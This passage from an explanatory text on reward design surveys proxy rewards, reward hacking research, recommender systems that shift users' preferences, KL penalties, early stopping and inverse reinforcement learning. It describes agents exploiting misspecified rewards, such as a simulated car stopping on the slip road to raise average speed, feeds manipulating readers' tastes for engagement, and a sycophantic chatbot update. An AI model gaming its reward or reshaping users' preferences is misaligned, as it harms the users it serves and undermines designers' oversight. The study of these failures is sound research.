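| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 across the logs, but the third reply has the highest reward and is the least acceptable. The correlation mostly reflects the comparison between the first two replies. An algorithm that maximises the reward will always give the third reply, so average acceptability will fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

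### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error if it leaves out something the user values. Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort per reply to split between answer quality, q, and hooks, h, such as an enticing title or a suggested next question. Users need some of each, and each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the true value is ln q + ln h. The assistant starts with q = 8, and its reward counts only hooks.

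| Hooks (the proxy) | Quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the reward works well because users have too few hooks. After h = 5, each further unit reduces the true value, which falls without limit as h approaches 10. A designer who checked the proxy only during the first few weeks would have seen it rise together with the true value.

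Adding quality to the reward as a second signal doesn't fix this if the reward is a weighted sum. Since h = 10 − q,

aq + bh = 10b + (a − b)q

The reward is highest when all the effort goes into quality if a is larger than b, or into hooks if b is larger. With equal weights, every split earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the best one. As with the mid-priced hotel, no fixed weights make the compromise score higher than every alternative.

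Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the problem with omitted attributes. In their model, true value rises with every attribute, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The proxy rises with the attributes it counts but ignores at least one. The optimiser moves step by step and eventually gets as close as it can to the proxy's maximum. They show that true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name if two further conditions hold:

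- For every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set, so that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition requires that, as an attribute grows, moving another unit of resources into it becomes almost worthless. This usually holds because of diminishing returns. The second condition matters just as much in practice. If quality could not fall below 4, rewarding hooks alone would end at a true value of 3.18, better than where the assistant started.

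Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only the first two, since well-being is very hard to measure. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, true value is 16. It can rise to 20, when all four are equal, but maximising this reward lowers it to about 14.1 and leaves no diversity or well-being. The loss is limited in this example because the cap on the sum of squares keeps every attribute within bounds.

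The theorem does not establish how soon the decline begins. A platform could improve its service for years by optimising an incomplete reward if it started far enough from the best trade-off.

### Which proxies are always safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

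Ranking individual replies correctly isn't enough. Suppose an assistant can be terse, normal or thorough:

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 5 | 8 |
| Thorough | 10 | 10 |
| Thorough 60% of the time, otherwise terse | 6 | 6 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, but it ranks normal replies above the random mixture, and the true reward ranks them below it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The result still holds if the agent can use only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

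With a finite set of policies, useful simplifications do exist. If a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally, a reward for only two of them is unhackable, but a reward for only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning both of the others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the general theorem, which claimed that such a simplification exists for any two policies that behave differently. If there are only two, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The corrected theorem requires policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line. The paper also extends the theory to an agent's model of its environment and finds no similar guarantee there. That is a concern for designers who train systems on simulated users, as Rieser and Lemon did with their music player.

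Almost every realistic proxy is hackable in this sense, so we learn little about how dangerous a particular proxy is from knowing that it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even if optimisation would never reach them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. By this test, an assistant that puts 6 units of effort into hooks has exceeded the best amount but isn't hacking its reward, while one that puts in 9 is.

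### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as the optimiser becomes more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, then trained agents of different sizes on them. As the agents grew, the true reward fell for five of the proxies. For four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size because the agent began to behave quite differently.

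In one simulation, an agent controls a car joining a busy motorway. The goal is to keep journeys short, but the reward is the average speed of traffic. Smaller agents merge the car, which slows the others a little, while larger agents stop it on the slip road. Stopping the car raises average speed because the other cars never have to brake, but it also raises average journey time because the stopped car makes no progress.

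This proxy correlated negatively with the true reward, but in the other environments a positive correlation didn't prevent hacking. Correlations there were lower after training than at the start but still high, and the true reward fell anyway.

The researchers wrote these proxies to be wrong, so the count of five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Greater capability also helped in some cases. In the Atari game, agents were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and usually scored more points, which was the true goal.

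The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests why the problem might grow as optimisers become more capable. Any practical reward compresses many features of a reply into one score, so a valid proof and an invented one may score the same. If the invented one takes less work, a capable optimiser will tend to produce it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the hooks example, where every level of quality earns the same reward.

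### Changing the user

So far we have assumed that the user's preferences stay fixed. In practice, what people see can change what they want, so an interactive system may be able to raise its reward by making its users easier to please.

Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of the posts in a varied feed. The same reader at first clicks on only 20% of posts about a political scandal, but after seeing ten of them develops a taste for the subject and clicks on 50%. Over the first ten posts, the varied feed gets 3 clicks and the scandal feed gets 2. Over 100 posts, the varied feed gets 30 and the scandal feed gets 47. A system that maximises only the next click would start with the varied feed, while one that maximises clicks over 100 posts would do better by showing the scandal posts and changing the reader's tastes.

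In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive with simulated users whose preferences drift towards what they expect to see. A system trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove nearly all the simulated users' preferences to the same narrow region, where their choices were more predictable. A "myopic" system, which maximised only immediate engagement, had a similar but weaker effect.

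To detect such shifts, the researchers also scored each user's chosen items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained a third system on the sum of all three scores.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
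| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the highest engagement, but the items it led people to choose would have been worthless to them at the start. The third system largely avoided this problem, but its loss of engagement was about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though it would probably be significant to a company whose income depends on engagement.

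The experiment shows that the incentive can exist, but it doesn't measure how strong it is on real platforms. The researchers built a world that rewards manipulation, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this. A real operator would also have to estimate preferences from clicks. When the researchers trained the long-term system on a learned model of users, the model put the sum of the system's three scores at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked this system below the penalised one, which may be enough for choosing between them.

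It is also hard to say which changes in preference are bad. People can come to love jazz because a recommender introduced them to it, and penalising the recommender for moving them away from their initial preferences would discourage that too. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They treat a few kinds of change as safe and penalise all others, even though some of these may be harmless.

Platforms still have reasons to optimise over long periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method for recommending Pins, the images that people save on Pinterest. Ideally, the method would optimise for whether users return, but it uses a proxy based on the actions they will probably take after opening a Pin. The system can bring users back by serving their interests or by changing them, and the log may look the same in both cases.

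### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most direct precaution is to limit how far optimisation can move a system from a policy that people already trust. Designers often measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving reply x, and Q(x) is the trusted policy's. The system maximises its average reward minus β times this divergence. In the three-reply example, the best policy's probabilities are the trusted policy's probabilities, each multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled to add up to 1.

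| Penalty β | Chance of the third reply | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty makes the reward useful again, because the policy learns to prefer the first reply to the second before it comes to favour the third. With a large penalty, the policy improves less, and with a small one, it mostly gives the third reply. The designer can't use the reward to choose the best β, because the reward increases with each row of the table.

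The penalty offers little protection when errors have heavy tails. Suppose a glitch gives one strange reply a reward of 10,000, and the trusted policy produces that reply once in a billion times. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average reward, but the divergence is only about 0.013. By comparison, drafting two replies and sending the higher-scoring one would produce a divergence of about 0.19. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Almost every reply would stay the same, so users would hardly notice the change, but they would gain nothing from the optimisation.

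Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict people's judgements of replies, and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward with a divergence of about 13, so this kind of hacking wasn't worthwhile there. Over-optimisation still occurs with such models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on the quality of the reply.

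*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by optimising language models against a learned proxy reward and scoring them with a separate "gold" reward model in place of people. At a given divergence from the starting model, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that experiment, the penalty was no better than training without one and stopping at the same divergence.

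How far it is worth going also depends on how much data the reward came from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence achieves nothing more. Doubling log M means squaring M, so a designer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, but those also used a large reward model instead of people. It describes a plateau, so it gives no warning of how far performance might fall for a designer who goes too far.

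Reward hacking is also hard to detect by measuring how much a policy's actions differ from those of a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tried this, and each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. A better policy also has to differ from the trusted one, so the size of the difference alone can't distinguish improvement from hacking.

### Stopping early

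If true value rises before it falls, the designer could stop training near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a stopping rule that prevented the decline in every case the researchers tried. But the rule is conservative, and using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Waiting for a visible decline has a smaller downside, but it requires some measure of true value, and a sudden shift like the one in the traffic simulation may come without warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a possible early sign, a probe score that rises before a model starts exploiting its reward often. Some saved versions of the models had high probe scores but were exploiting their rewards less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, their rate was 37%. Versions with low scores that were already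 exploiting their rewards 15% to 30% of the time had a rate of only 25% by then. To build such a test, researchers need examples that pass the proxy but fail the true goal, so they must already know what some failures look like.

### Guardrails and revised rewards

A *guardrail metric* is a quantity that the designer doesn't try to raise but won't allow to fall below some level. In the hooks example, the true value ends close to its best if the minimum quality is 4. If the minimum is 1, the true value ends at 2.20, which is worse than at the start. If the minimum is 8, quality can't fall at all, and the assistant can't improve because making better hooks would take effort away from quality.

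Guardrails work only for things the designer has thought of and can measure. The optimiser will also exploit the measure. If the guardrail checks quality by length, for example, the assistant can satisfy it with padding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation would be safe if the system left every unrewarded attribute unchanged and the proxy valued the other attributes correctly, but they recognise that this is hard to achieve when the set of attributes is large and partly unknown.

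Their other remedy is to keep changing the reward so that it targets whatever users would currently gain most from. At q = 8 and h = 2, another unit of hooks is worth about four times as much as another unit of quality, so rewarding hooks is sensible. At h = 5 the two are worth the same, and the designer should stop rewarding hooks. Operators do intervene after seeing results. Facebook changed its weights, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

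Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement this way only if the system changes slowly compared with how often people revise its reward, and never destroys value without gaining something on the proxy. Without the second assumption, only switching the system off at once is safe in the worst case. The designer also has to know what users would gain most from, which is the information missing in the first place.

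### Held-out surveys

A designer can get some of that information by asking users and keeping their answers out of the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high score from a learned reward isn't sufficient evidence. If the proxy has risen since the last version but reported satisfaction hasn't, the designer has a good reason not to release the new version.

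By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 answers for each version. At the rate Kuaishou gets answers, each version would need roughly 16 million video views or more. The designer also can't use answers held out for testing to improve the reward.

A held-out survey gradually becomes a target too if the designer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the designer releases the one with the best survey result. On average, that version will appear to be 1.9 standard errors better than it is. Surveying a fresh group of users about it removes this error but requires collecting another round of answers.

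Fresh answers still won't reveal errors that users haven't noticed, so the designer also has to check some replies for accuracy. If a feed has changed what its readers want, they may honestly say they are satisfied with it. To detect this change, the operator would have to compare the feed's readers with similar people who had used a different one, or ask readers when they start using the feed what they hope to get from it.

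## Inferring the reward from user behaviour

Operators have far more logs than survey answers, and some researchers try to infer from the logs alone what users want. They use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

Li and colleagues' Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) first models the user as the agent and infers a reward from unrated sessions. It then swaps the roles, making the system the agent, and optimises the system to give users more of that reward.

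### How the optimiser works

Each response from the system is a state s, described by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the page contains a timetable. The user's reward for reaching a state is

r(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

To estimate the weights θ, ISO assumes that people are more likely to have sessions that reward them more:

P(session) = exp(r(S₀) + r(S₁) + r(S₂) + …) / Z(θ)

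Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible sessions, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Sessions with equal rewards are equally likely, and a session worth 2 points more than another is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The algorithm, called *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, chooses the weights that make the logged sessions most probable.

Suppose people on a results page can either open a timetable, which leads to a train's departure time, or read a news story. If 88% open the timetable, a session with the timetable must be worth about 2 points more than one with the news story.

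Like PARADISE, the basic version of ISO uses a weighted sum, but it chooses the weights that best reproduce users' behaviour rather than their survey answers. A second, adversarial version replaces the sum with a neural network, so the reward no longer has to be linear. The reward network learns by distinguishing logged sessions from those produced by another network that imitates users.

Once it has a reward, ISO goes through these steps:

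1. Compute how a user who wants this reward would behave in the current system.
2. Swap the roles and use reinforcement learning to find the responses that earn this user the most reward.
3. Release the new version, let people adapt to it, collect new logs and infer the reward again.

The designer also has to specify which responses can follow which. A travel site can't confirm a hotel booking before it has the guest's payment details. Without such limits, the best system would always go straight to the page with the highest reward.

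### Tests on simulated users

Li and colleagues first tested ISO on 40 randomly generated systems, each with 64 states and four user actions. A quarter of the states gave the user a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing. In each round, ISO received 15,000 sessions of 30 to 40 steps.

The table shows the expected total reward for a user who behaves optimally, before and after about 100 rounds. In the column for mostly bad behaviour, 60% of the sessions came from users who chose the action an optimal user was least likely to choose.

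| Possible next states per action | Before | Unrated, optimal behaviour | Unrated, mostly bad behaviour | Exact score for every session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.92 | 4.21 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 3.41 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 4.08 |

The rise from 1.50 to 4.21 is an improvement of 181%, not the 281% that Li and colleagues list. Their figure is the new value divided by the old one. Likewise, the rise from 1.50 to 2.45 is 63%, not 164%.

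Unrated behaviour gave 92% of the gain from exact scores when there were eight possible next states, but only 35% when there were 32. More possible next states mean more possible sessions, which makes the reward harder to infer. Improving the system also made the sessions more alike, so the inference got worse with each round. This suggests that the reward would be hard to infer for a chat assistant, which can follow a message with almost any reply.

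Surprisingly, ISO improved the systems even when most sessions came from users who were avoiding their own rewards, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. A comparison with a randomly chosen reward would have shown how much of the gain depended on inferring the right one.

The second simulation used neural networks for the user, the system and the reward, with states described by 50 numbers and ten user actions. Li and colleagues ran three rounds on five systems. When the true reward was a simple formula, the average of 50 squared numbers, users' average total reward rose, even though ISO had to infer both the reward and the users' habits. When the true reward was a randomly initialised network, the gains were much smaller, and under some settings the first round made results worse. Li and colleagues fairly argue that real people's preferences aren't random, but the simple formula doesn't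 describe real preferences either.

Neither simulation involved real users. An algorithm with access to the true reward produced the optimal behaviour, so the tests show that ISO can work when its assumptions about users hold.

### Do people behave as the method assumes?

ISO assumes that users act nearly optimally. But people can't choose a page they don't know exists, so ISO will treat an excellent result that nobody scrolls down to as worthless. Random mistakes tend to average out over many sessions, but systematic ones don't. If a feed keeps people scrolling after they have lost interest, ISO will infer that they value the extra items. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study of online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

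According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried adding known human biases to the models by hand, or learning the biases from data. Both approaches need a way to tell a bias from a preference.

ISO also assumes that all users share roughly the same reward. Opposite preferences can cancel out in the pooled logs, as they do in a regression on everyone's ratings. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest including information about the user in the state, but they haven't tested this.

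The assumption that people continue because they are getting value is the most doubtful. During the Bing bug, people continued because they weren't. Take the invented engines from the discussion of Bing, where a better engine had 1.5 queries per session and a broken one had 2.5. If the chance of another query is constant, users search again after one query in three on the better engine and three in five on the broken one. In the maximum entropy formula, each further query multiplies a session's probability by e^θ, so

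θ = ln(1/3) = −1.10 on the better engine

θ = ln(3/5) = −0.51 on the broken engine

People make more queries on a broken search engine than on a working one, so queries on the broken engine look more worthwhile. A designer could correct this by adding a reward for leaving a search engine early. In a feed, leaving early may mean the user was bored, so the same correction could be wrong there.

Li and colleagues say their approach doesn't depend on any domain knowledge, but a designer has to know what a search engine is for to decide whether continuing is good or bad. The assumption that continuing shows value is chosen by hand, just like a positive weight on session length, and is harder to notice because it isn't in the formula.

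### Why behaviour fits many rewards

Even perfectly rational users don't reveal a unique reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy π optimal. For every state s and every alternative action a, the reward has to satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Each sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the user can expect from s′ onward. The condition requires that no alternative action lead to a higher expected total reward. Many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes both sides 0 whatever the user does.

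The maximum entropy method uses how often people make each choice to rule out some of these, but not all. In the timetable example, the 88% implies that the timetable page and the departure time are together worth 2 points more than the news story. Suppose the news story is worth 0. The timetable page could then be worth 2 and the departure time 0, or the timetable page could be a chore worth −5 and the departure time worth 7. The logs are equally likely in both cases, because nobody sees the page without the departure time or the departure time without the page.

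The two rewards lead to opposite redesigns. The system should show more timetables if people enjoy them, but give the departure time straight away if they find them a chore. ISO improves a system by changing which page follows which, so it relies on differences between rewards that the old logs may not resolve.

A designer can resolve this ambiguity by experiment. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing people with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, up to an added constant. Here, the designer could put the departure time on the results page for some users. If 99.9% of them choose it over the news story, the departure time is worth about 7, and the timetable must be worth −5.

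Experiments can't resolve a deeper ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe. Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees only the result. They call the second part the *planner*. Any behaviour fits each of these explanations:

| Reward | Planner |
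|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Does the same thing whatever the reward |

More generally, any reward can explain the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the three above are among the simplest. They also argue that reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation produces one that is about as simple, but in which the person wants the opposite. Their argument depends on how one measures simplicity, and they describe parts of it as only semi-formal.

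User behaviour can be ambiguous even after a designer rules out implausible explanations, such as that people using a search engine are trying to miss their trains. Someone who scrolls for an hour may be choosing well or may be unable to stop, and the two explanations imply opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's goals or rationality that can't be learned from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so a designer can draw on that shared judgement.

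*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that completely eliminating ambiguity and wrong models of behaviour will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A service that only gives out restaurants' phone numbers might be narrow enough.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a faulty reward still gives some evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer the intended reward from the written one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

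P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average intended reward a system would earn in those situations by following the written reward, and β reflects how well the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward.

Suppose the designer of the train assistant tests it only on answers taken from the timetable. After release, it can also answer from memory, which is faster but less reliable. The written reward has no term for where an answer comes from. A weight of −10 or +10 on answers from memory would have led to the same behaviour during testing, so the designer could have intended either.

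Under the written reward, the quick answer from memory scores 8.6 and the slower answer from the timetable scores 6.5. If the weight on memory could be anything from −10 to +10, the quick answer could score between −1.4 and 18.6. Its average score is still 8.6, so a system that maximised the average would still choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the option with the best worst case, which is the slower answer.

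"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target and keep off the grass. The training maps contained no lava, so the written reward didn't penalise it, but the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This remained true when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

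How well the method works depends on its list of possible intended rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that this list need not match the rewards the designer could have written, so it can include concerns that the designer's formula could not express. Caution also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

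Inverse reward design is useful when the designer wants the right thing but has left something out of the reward. But it recovers only what the designer wants, so if the designer wants more clicks, the system will become better at getting clicks.

### Learning how each user signals approval

In *interaction-grounded learning*, the system has to work out what a user's reaction means. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, give the example of a smart speaker that learns how a particular person shows pleasure or annoyance. The speaker hears a request, responds and observes the reaction, but nobody tells it whether the response was right.

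The algorithm learns a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which turns each reaction into an estimated reward. Maximising the estimated reward alone would fail, because a decoder that treats every reaction as approval would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the advantage over random actions:

V(π, ψ) − V(random, ψ) = (V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ

V(π, ψ) is the policy's average decoded reward, and V(π) is its true average reward, which the algorithm can't observe. Δψ is how much higher the decoder scores reactions to right actions than reactions to wrong ones. The equation holds if the reaction depends only on whether the action was right, and not on the request or the action itself.

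The right-hand side is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if the policy is always wrong and the decoder mistakes annoyance for pleasure. If one of ten possible actions is right, random actions succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy and decoder then score (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the reversed pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the algorithm can distinguish them by their scores. If there are only two actions and one is right, both pairs score 0.5 and the algorithm can't distinguish them. The method therefore works only if random actions are wrong most of the time.

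Xie and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits. The reaction was a picture of a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong. The algorithm reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% when it received the exact reward and 91% when it received the correct digit.

The 2021 method assumes that all users react in the same way. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets reactions depend on the action, which in a recommender system is the item shown, but not on the user. Maghakian and colleagues let users differ in how they show satisfaction, but assume that each user shows it in the same way for all content.

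Their algorithm estimates from a user's reaction which item the user saw. Suppose a system shows one of ten images at random. If people ignore most images, being ignored reveals little about which image they saw. But if a reaction raises the estimated probability of the image actually shown from 10% to 30%, the user probably felt strongly about it. The algorithm counts a reaction as strong when this probability more than doubles. This threshold relies on users being indifferent more than half the time.

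A strong reaction can be love or hate, so the designer also has to name a signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike. Maghakian and colleagues added this signal after a version without it sometimes learned to maximise clearly negative reactions. They compared both versions with a hand-engineered reward, using data from an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

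| Change from the hand-engineered reward | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negative signal | +7% (0 to +15%) | +3% (−2% to +5%) | +7% (−25% to +27%) |
| Without one | +1% (−7% to +9%) | −5% (−9% to −1%) | +34% (+14% to +56%) |

These results show no clear difference between the method and the hand-engineered reward. Maghakian and colleagues call the two equivalent beside the figures, but write in their discussion that the method outperforms the hand-engineered reward. Matching a hand-tuned reward without tuning one is still useful. In a separate comparison, the method led to far fewer dislikes than a policy trained only on clicks, and even to more clicks. The researchers did not ask users whether they were satisfied.

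In a simulation based on Facebook news posts, Maghakian and colleagues used the angry reaction as the negative signal. Their method requires that a satisfied user never gives this signal, which is doubtful for a reaction as ambiguous as anger. But the designer has to judge only one signal instead of setting a weight for every signal.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) checked a learned reward against the behaviour of live users. It trained a model to predict whether users would give a chat reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the assistant, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in online A/B tests. This is good evidence that a developer can predict how a new version will change such a signal before releasing it. However, the model learned from explicit reactions rather than inferring what users wanted from their other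 behaviour, and the test doesn't show whether replies that people love are better for them.

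## Learning the reward from user ratings and approval

A *satisfaction estimator* is a model trained to predict a user's rating from what happened in an interaction. A designer can use its prediction as the reward when the user left no rating. A PARADISE equation is a simple satisfaction estimator that can only compute a weighted sum of signals someone chose. Newer estimators are usually neural networks, which can work from the text of a conversation or a long viewing history.

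An estimator that minimises squared error learns to predict the average rating of interactions it can't tell apart. If the train assistant's estimator receives the conversation but not the timetable, it can't distinguish right departure times from wrong ones, so it predicts the same rating for both. More ratings won't help unless users notice wrong answers and the conversation contains some clue that the answers are wrong.

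### Asking only when unsure

Su and colleagues built an estimator for their Cambridge restaurant service, whose reward depends mainly on whether a call succeeds. After a call, the service could ask callers whether they had found all the information they were looking for. To avoid bothering them, it asked only when the estimator's prediction of their answer was uncertain.

A neural network first condensed each call into 64 numbers, which it had learned to do from 8,565 earlier calls without using any ratings. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that judges a new case by its similarity to earlier ones, then estimated the chance of success:

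P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Here μ is a score based on similar calls, σ is the uncertainty about that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The uncertainty is large if few rated calls resemble the new one. With μ = 2, the estimated chance of success is 92% if σ is 1, but only 74% if σ is 3. After the first 50 calls, the service asked for a rating only when the estimate was between 15% and 85%, so it would count the call with σ = 1 as a success and ask for a rating of the call with σ = 3.

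Paid testers trained three copies of the service on 850 calls each. The service used 454 ratings from the 2,550 calls, or 18%. Over the last 350 calls of each copy's training, testers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that used a rating from every call, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues think the estimator did better with fewer ratings because it allows for careless ones, while the other version treated every rating as correct.

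The estimator was worse at recognising failures. Testers reported 204 failures among the calls it was sure about, and it counted about half of them as successes, giving each of those the full 20-point bonus. Asking testers only when the estimator is unsure can't correct these mistakes, but a designer could find some by also asking after a few randomly chosen calls.

The testers' answers were also unreliable. Another version of the service learned only from calls where the tester's answer agreed with a check against the instructions, and it took about 700 calls to collect 500 such calls. The tester and the check therefore disagreed in nearly 30% of calls, often because the tester reported success without having completed the task. The 90.9% measures how often testers believed they had succeeded, so the true success rate may be much lower.

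### Ratings from experts

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) tested whether an estimator trained on one service could supply the reward for others. The training data were 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line. Three experts rated each call from 1 to 5 after every turn, and the median rating became the label, called *interaction quality*. Experts' ratings vary less than callers' do, but the experts could only infer what the caller needed.

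The estimator's inputs contain nothing about buses. They include whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident it was, and whether the system had to repeat a question. A call of T turns with a final quality of q earns

reward = 5(q − 1) − T

The best rating is worth 20 points, the same as a success in the restaurant service. Each grade is worth as much as five turns.

Averaged over the five grades, the estimator classified 54% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for guessing and 69% for people. An earlier testing method gave 75%, but its training and test sets contained overlapping parts of the same calls. The estimator was within one grade of the label 94% of the time. An error of one grade changes the reward by five points. Ultes considers such an error unimportant for the reward, but the dialogues in his later experiments averaged only five to eight turns.

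In those experiments, Ultes used the estimator to train systems for finding restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, and for choosing laptops. He compared these with systems trained on a reward for task success. The users were simulated, and their requests reached the systems with different rates of error.

| Error rate | Task success, trained on success | Task success, trained on quality | Turns, trained on success | Turns, trained on quality |
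|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 8.2 | 7.7 |

On average, task success barely fell, even though the quality reward didn't include it. In the San Francisco restaurant system, however, it fell from 90% to 84% at an error rate of 15%. Estimated quality rose by about 0.2 points at every error rate, but this is weak evidence of greater satisfaction because the same estimator had supplied the reward. The users were simulated, so their satisfaction couldn't be measured directly. Ultes cites an earlier experiment with real users in support of the general approach.

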